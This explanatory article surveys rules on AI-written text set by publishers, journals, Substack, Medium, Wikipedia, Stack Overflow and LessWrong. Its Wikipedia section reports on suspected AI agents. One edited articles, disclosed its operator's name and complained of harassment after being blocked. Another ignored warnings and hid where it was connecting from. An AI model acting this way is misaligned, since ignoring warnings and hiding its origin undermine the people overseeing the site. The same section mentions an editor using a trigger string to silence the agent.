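# Rules on generative AI in writing: what platforms, publishers and professional bodies permit

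## What do rules on AI in writing regulate?

Rules on AI in writing are the conditions that newsletter platforms, newspapers, magazines, book publishers, scholarly journals and writers' associations place on text written with generative AI. Nearly all date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They range from a ban on such text to a request for a footnote.

The rules regulate the use of large language models (LLMs), programs that developers train on large amounts of text so that they can write and rewrite prose on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. A writer types an instruction, sometimes adding notes or a draft, and within seconds has fluent text to use, edit or send back for another try. The text may contain falsehoods, including quotations and references that do not exist, which are usually called "hallucinations". The rules are hard to write because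 the same program can fix a comma or produce a chapter, so an editor who knows which program a writer used still knows almost nothing about what the writer did with it.

### From spelling to whole drafts

The lightest use of an LLM in writing is correcting the spelling of prose the writer has already written. Research (finding sources, summarising papers) is somewhat heavier, followed by brainstorming, where the LLM offers ideas the writer can take or leave, and outlining, where it proposes the order of the argument or plot. In all these uses, the sentences are still the writer's own. Sentence polishing changes them a phrase at a time, and translation replaces every word but keeps the content. The heaviest uses are drafting passages and drafting the whole text, which a few writers then publish unedited.

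People disagree about the order. Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting* (2026), by a group of ghostwriters and editors, has a checklist of AI uses, ordered roughly from least to most likely to bother a client. It begins with transcribing interviews. Outlines come late, among the "generative uses" and far from brainstorming. The last specific item is generating text that nobody will revise, which is the only use on the list that the group advises against.

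Surveys suggest that many writers fall between avoiding AI and publishing AI text unedited. According to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Issues Contract Clause Changes to Account for AI*, 47% of the writers who used AI in 2023 used it for grammar, 29% for brainstorming, 14% for structuring drafts and about 7% for generating text. In a later survey, described in Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers’ Attitudes Toward AI* (2025), 63% generated text that they then edited, and only 7% generated text for publication. The later survey included marketing and public relations writers, who were among the heaviest users, so comparing the two surveys is a poor way to measure change. But they suggest that revising AI drafts is ordinary practice, at least in some trades.

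AI-generated text is text whose wording an LLM produced, even if a person edited it afterwards. AI-assisted text is text that a person worded, with an LLM helping in research, outlining or correction. Amazon makes nearly the same distinction for people who publish their own books through its KDP service. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors* explains that they must declare any text or translation that an AI tool created, however much they edited it, but need not declare a tool that only refined or corrected what they had written. Any such distinction is weakest when a tool polishes text, because enough small improvements can leave very little of the original wording. Under Amazon's definition, the result still counts as the author's own.

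### Four kinds of rule

A ban prohibits AI-generated text, or any text made with AI, whether or not the writer discloses it. The *AI Policy* of The A.V. Club, an entertainment site, bans reviews, lists, essays and other editorial content written by generative AI, but lets writers use a spelling and grammar checker. According to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026), *The New Atlantis*, an American journal about science and technology, went further in December 2026 by also banning AI editing, including grammar fixes.

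Gotham Ghostwriters' group argues that nobody can obey an instruction to use no AI at all, because web searches and grammar checkers now have AI built into them. This is a good objection to a ban on AI tools, but a weaker one to a ban on AI-generated text, which a writer can obey by leaving the grammar checker off.

A permitted-use list states which uses of AI are allowed and which are not. Christianity Today (2026), an American evangelical magazine, lets its writers use AI to transcribe interviews, and to search if they check every source themselves. They may not use it for pitching, outlining, arguing or phrasing. The magazine also bans Grammarly and Copilot in Microsoft Word but allows traditional spell-check. Other lists set different limits. Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* allows contributors to the science magazine to use AI for brainstorming and light copy-editing, but not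 for line editing, the heavier reworking of sentences. The magazine Wayfare allows AI help with outlining and even with refining sentence structure, but also requires that the words be the named author's, and contributors may find these rules hard to reconcile.

Under a disclosure rule, a writer may use AI in some or all of these ways if she reports it to the editor, the platform or the reader. Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* (2026) asks authors to report any use that "significantly affected" the substance, originality or reliability of an article. This includes generating a thesis, drafting large sections or running an empirical analysis, but not minor copy-editing or help in finding sources. A published article must disclose the reported use in a footnote. The journal lets authors judge what is significant, which is sensible given how many uses there are, but two honest authors could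 report the same work differently.

The last kind, certification, is voluntary. A certification mark is a licensed logo showing that a work meets a standard. For example, the Authors Guild, an association of American writers, licenses its Human Authored mark for books that a person wrote. A book without the mark may also have been written by a person, since its author may never have applied.

### Where the rules stand and what they can impose

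The consequences for a writer depend a good deal on which document contains the rule. Platforms put their rules in terms of service, which users accept when they sign up. These terms let a company label a post, stop recommending it, stop paying for it or close the account. The company may choose to do very little. When the newsletter platform Substack began letting readers scan posts for AI, a spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt* that the tools were not meant to penalise AI-assisted writing and did not affect discovery.

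Magazines and journals rely on submission guidelines, and the usual penalty is rejection. Under the University of Toronto Faculty of Law Review's *Generative AI Use Policy*, editors who suspect undisclosed drafting may run a paper through an AI detector, software that estimates from the wording alone how much of a text an LLM produced. They may then reject the paper at their discretion. Some publications also penalize writers after accepting their work. Christianity Today will cancel a commission if it believes the writer broke its policy, and Stanford Law Review may withdraw an acceptance over hallucinated sources. Journals can also retract published papers. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises scholarly journals, has made undisclosed AI use grounds for retraction.

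Contracts add legal consequences. California Law Review's *AI Author Policy* (2026) requires every author whose article is accepted to sign an agreement on AI use and disclosure. Most book contracts contain a warranty, a legally binding promise that the manuscript is the author's own original work, which can restrict AI use even if the contract doesn't mention AI. The Authors Guild says that including more than a de minimis (trivial) amount of AI-generated text breaks this promise, and that using a plot that came entirely from an AI may break it too. The Guild's guide for authors cites no court ruling for this, but its *AI Best Practices for Publishers* reports that publishers have already cancelled several books over suspected AI text.

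The Authors Guild has also added a clause on authors' own use of AI to its model contract. The version that Kill Zone Blog (2026) reproduces requires the author to disclose any AI-generated text and limits it to either a de minimis amount or 5%, whichever the parties choose. The two limits may not be equivalent, since 5% of an 80,000-word novel is 4,000 words, which is a whole chapter in many novels.

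Prize rules determine who is eligible, so organisers can reject an entry or withdraw an award. Writers' associations have codes of conduct, and the harshest penalty they can impose on a member is expulsion. Much of what associations publish carries no penalty. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Issues Updated AI Best Practices for Writers* (2026) notes that the Guild's advice on AI consists of "guidelines, not rules".

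### What the rules are for

Editors and associations give several reasons for having rules, and a rule that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

Accuracy is the easiest to explain, because LLMs make things up. Stanford Law Review roughly takes the view that a duty to check is enough. It treats an error that came from AI like any other error and holds the author responsible for the whole article. Mills and Russo (2026), in *The American Conservative’s AI Writing Policy*, argue that a journalist can answer for an article only if he wrote all of it, including the dull background paragraphs, because routine digging for context sometimes turns up a fact that changes the story. I think this accurately describes how reporters catch mistakes.

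It is weaker as an argument about responsibility, because people have long put their names to ghostwritten books and have had to answer for what was in them.

Readers' trust is a separate matter, since an accurate piece can still mislead people about who wrote it. Mills and Russo cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 94% of respondents thought it important to know whether AI had generated a piece of media. A disclosure rule would tell them, so the figure gives no particular support to the ban that the two editors adopted. The editors of *The New Atlantis* have a different reason. As Neely (2026) summarises it in *Human authorship is becoming a premium product*, they think an essay must let the reader hear someone speaking on the other end. If they are right, AI prose fails as an essay even when the author discloses it.

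The same editors were also receiving far more submissions. Before ChatGPT, *The New Atlantis* got fewer than ten unsolicited submissions in a typical month; in July 2026 it got 83, and detectors flagged AI use in a growing share of them. IFWG Publishing's *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026) describes the same problem at a small publisher of speculative fiction but gives no figures. Disclosure rules and bans reduce the number of submissions only if people who send AI prose comply with them.

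*The New Atlantis* has therefore put the burden of proof on writers. Its editors will presume that anything that reads like AI is AI unless the author proves otherwise, and they don't have to explain their doubts. The natural proof is process evidence, such as drafts, notes, timestamps or recordings of typing. The policy probably saves editors time, but it burdens honest writers whose style happens to resemble a chatbot's, as well as anyone whose own writing a detector labels as AI-generated (a false positive). *Christianity Today*, whose ban on AI phrasing is nearly as strict, concedes that detectors are fallible and promises to assume the best of its writers.

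Copyright calls for narrower disclosure. The US Copyright Office does not protect material that AI generated without human authorship, and the Authors Guild warns that knowingly hiding such material in a registration application can amount to fraud on the Office. A publisher therefore needs to know which passages an LLM wrote, but it does not need to tell readers for copyright purposes. It also has little reason to ask about brainstorming, because copyright covers the expression of ideas, not the ideas themselves.

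Some rules aim to protect writers' livelihoods. *Written By*, the magazine of the screenwriters' union, recalls the fear that studios would use AI to make fewer writers do more work. A studio could do this even if it disclosed every AI-written page and checked it for errors, so limits on employers address the problem more directly. Certification might also help if readers will pay extra for human work. Neely reads the *New Atlantis* ban as a pricing decision of this sort, but the editors want a norm that everyone shares and hope to avoid "human expression for the elect and slop for the masses".

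The Authors Guild also complains that companies trained every major commercial LLM on books without the authors' permission. No rule about wording can address this complaint, because a novelist who only brainstorms with an LLM is using the same model as one who has it write the book.

### Chronology, November 2022 to December 2026

The early measures mostly restrained studios and publishers. Since 2024, more and more of them have restrained writers.

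- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 2023: American screenwriters went on strike, with AI as one of the issues, and the Authors Guild drafted clauses requiring an author's consent to AI translation, audiobook narration and cover art.
- February 2024: the Authors Guild (2024) published its first best practices for writers who use AI.
- January 2025: the Guild opened its Human Authored programme to members, as Lit Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* recounts.
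- August 2025: COPE updated its policy on undisclosed AI use.
- December 2025: the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association barred work written wholly or partly with an LLM from its Nebula Awards.
- January 2026: California Law Review introduced its author agreement.
- March 2026: the Guild extended Human Authored to non-members and publishers.
- April 2026: Christianity Today set out its list for writers, and Gotham Ghostwriters issued its guidelines.
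- May 2026: the Guild revised its best practices.
- July 2026: Substack introduced AI scans and optional "How I make this" statements, according to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content*.
- August 2026: the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published a largely AI-written article as an experiment and then prohibited AI-authored content, as told in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.
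- October 2026: *The American Conservative* announced its ban, and the provost of Dartmouth College resigned in a dispute over undisclosed AI use in his publications, an accusation that he denies, as Palfrey (2026), in *Academic Writing and AI*, notes.
- November 2026: more than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter to keep human judgment central to their use of AI, Blake reports.
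- December 2026: news spread of the *New Atlantis* ban.

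## What do newsletter and blogging platforms allow?

Newsletter and blogging platforms publish articles without an editor reading them first, so unlike magazines, they can apply their rules only after publication. Substack allows AI-generated text but since July 2026 has let readers check for it. Medium, a blogging site that pays its writers, decided in 2024 to stop paying for AI-generated text.

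### How Substack's scan works

On 21 July 2026 Substack built Pangram, a commercial AI detector, into its website and app. According to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun, a former Substack product manager, kept telling people at the company to work with Pangram. In June she introduced Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, to Max Spero, who runs Pangram.

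Any reader can scan a Substack post for AI text. On the website, the reader opens the menu at the top right of the post, picks "scan for AI text" and gets a percentage (McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*). Readers who don't run a scan see no result. The scan also covers comments, replies and notes (short items in Substack's social feed), but according to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans*, the text must be longer than 100 words and published after the feature launched. Substack dates from 2017, so years of older posts are exempt.

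Pangram divides a text into segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and classifies each one as a whole, according to an explanation from Spero relayed by a software developer who writes at techtrenches.dev. If an LLM wrote 50 words of a 200-word segment, Pangram may count all 200 as AI. A score of 54% therefore doesn't mean that an LLM wrote 54% of the words. A 120-word comment is presumably a single segment, so its score would depend on one classification.

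Writers can run the same detector, Pangram, on a draft. At launch, according to Miller's *This is the Line* (2026), a writer opened the draft, continued to the publishing page, clicked "Scan for AI text" and waited for the report. The option to disable detection was in a menu in the report, so writers had to scan a draft before they could opt out. Substack dropped that requirement on 23 July, two days after the launch, but writers still have to switch scanning off one post at a time. Readers who try to scan a post with detection switched off get the message "AI detection unavailable".

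A writer can also switch detection off after publishing. A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media that writers can report and remove reader scans they "believe are mistaken", which seems to leave the decision to the writer. If so, a writer can remove an accurate result as easily as a false one. This protects people whom the detector wrongly flags, but it makes scans a poor way to catch anyone determined to hide AI use.

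The last tool is the "How I make this" statement, a note in the writer's own words that appears whenever someone scans her work. It is under "Details" in the publication's settings, according to *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?* A writer sets it once for everything she publishes, and can use it to explain what a percentage doesn't show. Releasebot's *Substack Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the company's announcements, includes several of the first statements. Plum Sykes wrote only "No AI to see here darlings!" The economist Claudia Sahm writes that the first draft is always hers and that she uses AI in editing, mostly for clarity. A writer called Nate talks for 10 or 15 minutes to get his thoughts into a transcript, then drafts with an LLM until the text expresses what he means. He tells readers that if a scan flags the result as AI-assisted, "that's accurate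 and expected". Anthony Lawrance, a former editor, says he uses Claude as he once used a team of reporters.

Readers have to take these statements on trust. A reader who doubts Sykes can run the scan, but it won't help much in checking Sahm's claim to have written the first draft, because a detector examines only the final wording. Some writers have looked for other signals. Simon Haisell, who publishes the newsletter Footnotes and Tangents, records himself reading every post aloud, which shows at least that he has read it. He calls this the easiest way to let readers know they are dealing with a human.

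### From scans on request to automatic labels

Substack said the July tools did not change discovery (which posts the platform shows to people who don't already subscribe), but the company was already considering further measures. IT之家's *Substack导入AI检测工具Pangram* (2026), a Chinese technology report from the day after the launch, mentions possible settings for AI in replies and recommendations.

Substack introduced some of this on 14 October, with preferences that let readers see less video, for instance, or mute keywords (*You told us you wanted more control over your feed*, 2026). One preference automatically labels AI-generated material in the feed, so readers can turn it on once instead of scanning each post. The announcement leaves open whether the labels cover posts whose writers have disabled detection. If they don't, anyone who publishes AI text in bulk can avoid a label by disabling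 detection, but if they do, the writer's right to opt out is weaker than it was in July.

Best discussed the next step that month with the music producer Rick Rubin, in a conversation Releasebot also reprints. Rubin had feared that Substack would put a score at the top of every article and perhaps hold back work made with AI, even good work, though he was comfortable with a score that readers chose to see. Best said the company would never show scores by default, but suggested that people browsing for something new might choose to see less AI-generated work. Unlike a label, this filter would change the order of the feed for readers who used it. If enough of them did, writers who use AI would find it harder to gain subscribers, even without a penalty from Substack.

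### Best's argument about expectations

Best explained his reasons in a post called "Against Claudefishing". The word combines Claude with catfishing, which means luring someone online with a false identity. In the passage McPhee quotes, Best says the problem arises from "a mismatch between a reader’s expectation and reality" and is worst when people unwittingly give their attention to something "with no human thought on the other end". He told readers that Substack's own staff use AI to write software and do research, and that people should be free to choose their tools, but "people should know what they’re getting".

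He also argues that when readers have to wonder whether a text is real, they lose trust in authors generally, which threatens the income of all writers, including those who use AI with care. If he is right, honest writers need some way to distinguish themselves, and a platform that doesn't provide one lets careless writers reduce everyone's income.

If the fault lies in the mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, the same text can be deceptive in one newsletter and acceptable in another. A reader who has seen Nate's statement and keeps reading has no grounds for complaint. This is a good reason for Substack to choose disclosure over a ban. It also makes the statement the more important of the two tools, since only the writer can tell readers what to expect.

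The scan fits the argument less well, because Best worries about the absence of human thought, while Pangram estimates where the wording came from. Nate's posts have thought behind them but might well get a high AI score, while clichés typed out by hand should score close to zero. Best conceded much of this to Rubin, saying that detectors "only detect the last mile", and he considers this a more important limitation than false positives. He defends the scan by saying that AI wording and a lack of thought usually go together in practice, since most of the wholly generated material on a site like LinkedIn comes from people who asked for something quick or for thousands of viral posts. That may be true, but he offers no figures for it, and the people who object most to the scan say they don't work that way.

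### Writers' objections

One of them is Monica Hebert, a 70-year-old writer who uses AI and calls the scan a moral purity test in disguise. Substack quoted her at length three days after the launch. She writes that a detector can't show who had the original idea, rejected the first version or rewrote the ending, and that "It cannot tell you who supplied the life." Her readers, she says, can tell that a real woman is present. If so, she has done nothing wrong by Best's own test, because her readers are getting what they expect. Her difficulty is with strangers, who may see the score before they have read enough of her work to form any expectation.

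Mack Collier, who wrote for 20 years without AI, told his readers he would not apologise for using it. He said without it he would publish less and his posts would be less structured. His reasons support allowing AI, which Substack does, more than they support not telling readers about it.

Writers who don't use AI worry instead about being falsely accused of it. The ghostwriter Alice Lemee said that a single false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. Even if Pangram rarely makes such mistakes, they matter because any stranger can run the test and repeat the result elsewhere. Switching detection off offers only limited protection, because readers see a notice that it is off, which techtrenches.dev calls "its own kind of verdict". Turning it off will probably look more suspicious as more writers leave it on.

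Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes the newsletter Slow AI, objects that the scan starts from suspicion, when readers and writers need ways to build trust. He likes the "How I make this" statements and wants Substack to encourage those instead of a score. Miller, who discloses his own use of AI, would prefer Substack to drop the detector. If it stays, he wants one switch for a whole publication.

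The developer at techtrenches.dev complains more broadly that Substack created the conditions for the problem and then gave readers a tool for inspecting writers. In 2024 the company told new writers that those who posted three or more thoughtful notes in their launch week gained 50% more subscribers than those who didn't. In 2025 it advised them to publish regularly so that their work stayed visible. Writers who have to post constantly to be seen have an obvious reason to use an LLM. The 50% figure doesn't show that posting notes brings subscribers, since the keenest writers probably do more of everything, but the encouragement to post was clear. The developer admits to having no data that connect the advice with AI text. Still, "Against Claudefishing" apparently mentions the feed only by including ranking in a list of things Substack might consider later, and a company worried about mass-produced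 posts might be expected to look at what its own feed rewards.

Some readers welcomed the scan. One commenter wrote that she came to the site every day for "the HUMAN content". Nobody seems to have published figures on how many readers run scans or how many writers have disabled them, so the comments are a poor guide to what most Substack users think.

### How much AI text is there?

The most widely quoted measurement comes from Pangram itself, which published a scan of just over a million social media posts on 9 July 2026, twelve days before Substack introduced its detector. The scan flagged 21.9% of Substack posts as AI-generated or AI-assisted, the lowest share of any platform in the study. It flagged more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn, a figure Best cited in his announcement as an example of what he wanted Substack to avoid.

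Pangram sells AI detection and benefits when people think AI text is widespread, so an independent count would be more credible. The 21.9% figure also combines AI-generated and AI-assisted posts, which most rules treat differently. Each post counts equally whether its newsletter has ten readers or a hundred thousand, so the AI share of what people read on Substack could be much higher or lower.

Karen Spinner, a Substack writer, looked for signs of AI writing without using a detector. She counted one sentence construction that LLMs overuse in about 16,800 posts across 31 categories, techtrenches.dev reports. It was about five times as common as before ChatGPT. Newsletters that started after late 2022 used it more than twice as often as older ones, and it was most frequent in the smallest and newest. Spinner accepts that nobody can tell from one sentence who wrote it. People may also pick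 up the construction from reading AI prose, which would raise her count even if they wrote their posts without an LLM. Her figures are good evidence that the style has spread, but weaker evidence of how many posts are AI-generated.

Substack has also surveyed its writers. *The Coming Substack Collapse*, a newsletter essay, cites a study the company published in 2025, in which more than half of the writers who used AI had started within the past year. The essay concludes that use had doubled in twelve months, which follows if few people had stopped in the meantime. But 56% of the users said they used AI for ideas and brainstorming, which a writer can do while still wording every sentence herself. A survey like this can show how many writers use AI, but not how much of the published text is AI-generated.

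### Medium and the money

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Medium also began asking writers to tell readers when they had used AI. From 1 May 2024, it barred AI-generated writing from its paywall, where writers earn money, even if the writer disclosed the AI use.

Medium's definition of AI-generated writing is much narrower than the one used so far. It covers writing that is mostly the work of an AI program, with little or no editing, fact-checking or other change by a person, and Medium decides how much editing counts as "little". Using AI to outline or to check spelling and grammar doesn't count. If a writer has an LLM draft a whole story and then revises it heavily, Medium doesn't consider it AI-generated, but Amazon would require her to declare it if she published it as a book.

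The way Medium pays writers helps explain why it went further than Substack. Readers buy a membership of the whole site, and Medium shares the money among writers according to what members read. Someone who posts hundreds of generated stories, each read for only a few minutes, takes money that would otherwise go to other writers. Labelling the stories would not prevent this, but refusing to pay for the ones Medium can recognise does, and it removes most of the reason to post them.

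On Substack, readers pay for individual newsletters and can cancel them. Money paid for an AI-written newsletter doesn't come out of another writer's share, though it may compete for the same household budget. Substack's income comes from the same payments. As the company writes in *Demystifying the feed*, "We only make money when you make money." By June 2026 more than 100,000 publishers were earning money there, and the top ten together made over $100 million a year. A ban on AI would cost Substack its share of what publishers who use AI earn. But Substack also loses if readers stop believing a person is behind the newsletters they pay for. Letting readers check, while leaving writers free to use AI, is a way to keep both groups, and I suspect this explains the policy at least as well as the philosophy in Best's post.

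In 2026 Substack began arranging sponsorships between brands and its bestselling writers, and Axios describes the scan as a bet that sponsors, as well as subscribers, value authenticity. The feed has also become more important to Substack's income. In the six months to October 2026, the app brought in nearly 800,000 paid subscriptions, more than half of them directly from notes. The company therefore has a financial interest in a busy feed, where quick AI text does best.

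Beehiiv, a rival newsletter host, allows AI if the result supports the creator's "original voice", has substance, is editorially relevant and avoids manipulative practices, according to Axios's summary. These are mostly tests of quality, and a newsletter written without AI could also fail some of them. Because Beehiiv earns much of its money by charging publishers for its software, it has less reason than Medium to care who worded a newsletter. But it has good reason to keep out spam, which can lead email services to block messages from its other customers.

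LinkedIn depends more on traffic. Most people post there to promote themselves or their companies. LinkedIn doesn't pay them, but it benefits from having more posts to show visitors. For a time it offered members a button to rewrite their posts with AI. Best told Rubin that after Substack introduced its scan, LinkedIn removed the button and added an option to report a post as "AI slop". Best is not a neutral source, since he mocked LinkedIn when he announced the scan. But the reversal makes commercial sense, because extra posts benefit LinkedIn only while people are willing to scroll through them.

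## What do Wikipedia and discussion forums allow?

Wikipedia and many discussion forums also publish text before anyone has checked it, but they rely on unpaid volunteers or small teams of moderators to check it. Since 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia has banned nearly all AI-generated text from its articles. LessWrong and the EA Forum, which have many long, argumentative posts, still accept it if it is labeled as AI-generated.

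### English Wikipedia's guideline

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) prohibits contributors from using them to generate or rewrite article content. The stated reason is that LLM text often violates the site's core content policies, which require articles to be neutral, rely on published sources that readers can check, and contain no original research.

The first of two exceptions lets an editor ask an LLM for corrections to her own writing and adopt some of them after review, provided the LLM adds no content. She still has to be careful, because an LLM may change a sentence so much that the cited source no longer supports it. At first this exception covered "refinements". A week later it covered only "basic copyedits", in the wording that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces. The change matters because refining a clumsy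 paragraph could easily mean rewriting it. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rules but isn't one of them, "basic" means spelling, punctuation, formatting and small repairs such as splitting an overlong sentence.

The second exception is for translating articles from other language editions. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires editors to know both languages well enough to confirm the translation. They must also remove any hallucinations, check that the text fairly reflects the original article's sources, and follow the usual translation procedures, including attribution. Checking the sources is probably the most work, because the translator has to read them as well as the article. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a non-profit that pays translators monthly stipends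 and uses LLMs to automate most of the work. Editors noticed that some of its translations introduced errors.

Editors may also use an LLM for tasks other than writing text, such as suggesting an outline, criticising a paragraph or finding repetition in a long article. The information page asks them to mention any LLM that generated or modified text in the edit summary, the short note attached to each change. It also tells them not to have an LLM compose their comments in discussions. Other editors may hide such comments, and someone who keeps posting them may be blocked.

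The guideline limits how editors may punish one another. Some people write like an LLM, so style or language alone is not enough to justify a sanction. Editors should also consider the person's recent edits and whether the text complies with the content policies. This makes sense given the reason for the ban, because someone with a stiff style whose sources support every sentence has not harmed the encyclopedia.

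The standard for removing text is lower. If editors are certain or nearly certain that an LLM wrote a passage, they may remove it without finding a specific error, and anyone who wants to keep it has to show that it complies with the rules. Editors often can't be that certain, though some contributors admit to using AI when asked.

People can still be accused of using AI. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article that the editor had mostly written. Complaints to the site's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that operates Wikipedia, had not resolved the matter. This is only one side of the dispute, but it shows that such disputes can last a long time.

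### How editors came to adopt it

In 2023 many Wikipedia editors thought a ban on text from large language models (LLMs) was too harsh. A proposed Wikipedia policy would have allowed LLM text if the editor checked it and disclosed which model produced it, but the proposal never won consensus.

Wikipedia's first measures dealt with the worst articles. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, administrators gained the power to delete obviously machine-generated, unchecked articles at once, as heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains. On 24 November (Willison, 2025), editors adopted a short guideline against using LLMs to generate new articles from scratch. It did not mention adding AI paragraphs to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

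An attempt to expand the guideline failed, although the discussion showed a consensus for something in the same spirit. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the version that passed in March, told 404 Media that more and more reports to administrators concerned LLMs and that "editors were being overwhelmed" (*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*).

Wikipedia editors then encountered a suspected AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human direction. In early March an account called TomWikiAssist created several articles and edited others, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who review new articles recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March. The account then said it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, which seemed to silence it,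 and another blocked the account.

Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages. When an editor asked on the agent's talk page what its purpose had been, it posted a long answer that included its alleged operator's name. Someone tried the string again, this time without effect, and the account posted a complaint of harassment. Administrators then blocked it from editing its talk page too. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that the operator, an executive at a financial firm, had launched the agent because he thought Wikipedia was missing important material.

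Wikipedia already had a rule against "bot-like" editing, but editors had written it for fast, high-volume programs, and this account worked at a human pace. Some editors suspected that the account was a person pretending to be a bot. Another replied that they would have to respond the same way in either case. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and concealed where it was connecting from.

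The new guideline passed the next day, by 40 votes to 2 in 404 Media's count. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can run "24 hours per day" and do damage on a scale no human editor could match. That may well happen, but TomWikiAssist itself did little damage to the encyclopedia, and the steady growth in ordinary LLM cases seems a better explanation for the vote.

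### The cost of checking

An LLM can produce an encyclopedia article in seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that the article has 20 citations and a volunteer needs three minutes to find each source and see whether it supports the sentence. Checking them all takes an hour. Even if only two are bad, she has to check all 20 because she doesn't know which two. A source that exists only in a library would take far longer.

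Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new editors, describes in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* how it spot-checked their citations to make sure the sources were real. A search will often expose an invented source. But Wiki Education has also warned that AI text often makes claims that can't be verified in the sources it cites, and a volunteer can discover this only by reading those sources.

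The information page describes an informal social contract under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Before LLMs, this was partly self-enforcing because even a bad article took time to write, which limited how many one person could add. LLMs removed that limit without adding volunteers to do the cleanup.

Opponents of a similar ban on German Wikipedia argued that a text's quality should matter, not how it was written, according to heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*. This seems right for readers, but volunteers can't know an article's quality until they have checked it, and they don't have time to check everything. A ban lets them remove an article that begins "Here is your Wikipedia article on" without looking up any of its sources.

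Presuming that AI text is bad saves time only when it is easier to tell where a text came from than whether it is accurate. If a contributor has removed the obvious signs of AI use, volunteers still have to read the sources. The argument for this presumption will also weaken as models make fewer mistakes, because human editors misread sources too.

Wikipedia has since tried to catch some AI text before publication. On 24 September 2026, the English edition began warning people who paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot, and the other editions followed on 8 October. The warning requires no work from volunteers, but contributors can presumably ignore it or retype the text.

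### Other language editions

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. In a poll that ended on 15 February 2026, contributors to the German edition voted 208 to 108 to ban text generated or edited by an LLM. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a* (2026), the ban also covers discussion pages. Contributors may still use AI for research, for fully checked translations and for correcting spelling and grammar, but they may not copy its suggestions for phrasing.

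English Wikipedia now allows only basic copyedits with AI, so its rule is close to the German edition's on what people may write. The German rule is more explicit about punishment, since repeat offenders can be blocked permanently. But it allows blocks only when the evidence is very clear, which will be rare if detection is as poor as the critics believe. One critic called the ban well-intentioned but unenforceable "without detection methods and procedures". Some opponents also wanted such a far-reaching decision to require a two-thirds majority, which the ban missed by three votes out of 316 cast.

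The German rule also bars contributors from citing recognisably AI-generated sources. During the vote, heise online pointed out that this could cause trouble with scientific publications, because many reputable journals let authors use LLMs if they disclose it.

Spanish Wikipedia prohibits using LLMs to create or expand articles and lacks the English edition's detailed exceptions for editing and translation, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*. The Spanish rule is stricter as written, but it may still allow some of the same uses, since fixing the grammar of an existing paragraph neither creates nor expands an article.

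Other communities are more welcoming. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) describes WikiVault, a popular tool on Korean Wikipedia that helps people translate and draft articles. A contributor to Wikipedia in Kannada, a language of southern India, calls AI-assisted writing a "game changer" but warns that checking the facts takes a lot of time.

Small Wikipedia editions have the most to gain from writing quickly with AI, but the fewest people to check the results. In the worst case so far, faulty AI-supported translations increasingly flooded Greenlandic Wikipedia. Its administrator, who was not a native speaker, asked the community to discuss the edition's future, and it has since shut down.

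The German and English editions of Wikipedia can at least organise a response to bad AI-generated text. More than 200 volunteers have registered for the English clean-up project, which has been finding and removing such text since 2023, and over 100 have joined a similar German effort.

### Stack Overflow, LessWrong and the EA Forum

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, within a week of the program's release. The answers were easy to produce and looked plausible, but too many were wrong, and volunteers couldn't keep up. In 2023 the company that owns the site restricted moderators' power to suspend users for suspected AI text because it feared false accusations, and many moderators went on strike. The ban stayed in place after the dispute. In March 2026 Lebleu credited Stack Overflow's and German Wikipedia's policies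 with having "paved the way" for other communities.

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, began with a 2025 policy that required writers who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes for a 1,000-word post. They also had to verify the content and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the style requirement amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

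LessWrong replaced its earlier LLM policy in 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* LLM output must now go in a visibly distinct block that names the model. This includes LLM-written text that a person then edited, and a person's text that an LLM "substantially" edited, which Amazon would treat as the author's own. Text that an LLM only lightly edited needs no block, and neither does a post that someone researched with an LLM but worded themselves. Software rejects posts that score above a threshold for AI text outside the blocks, whether or not the author is new.

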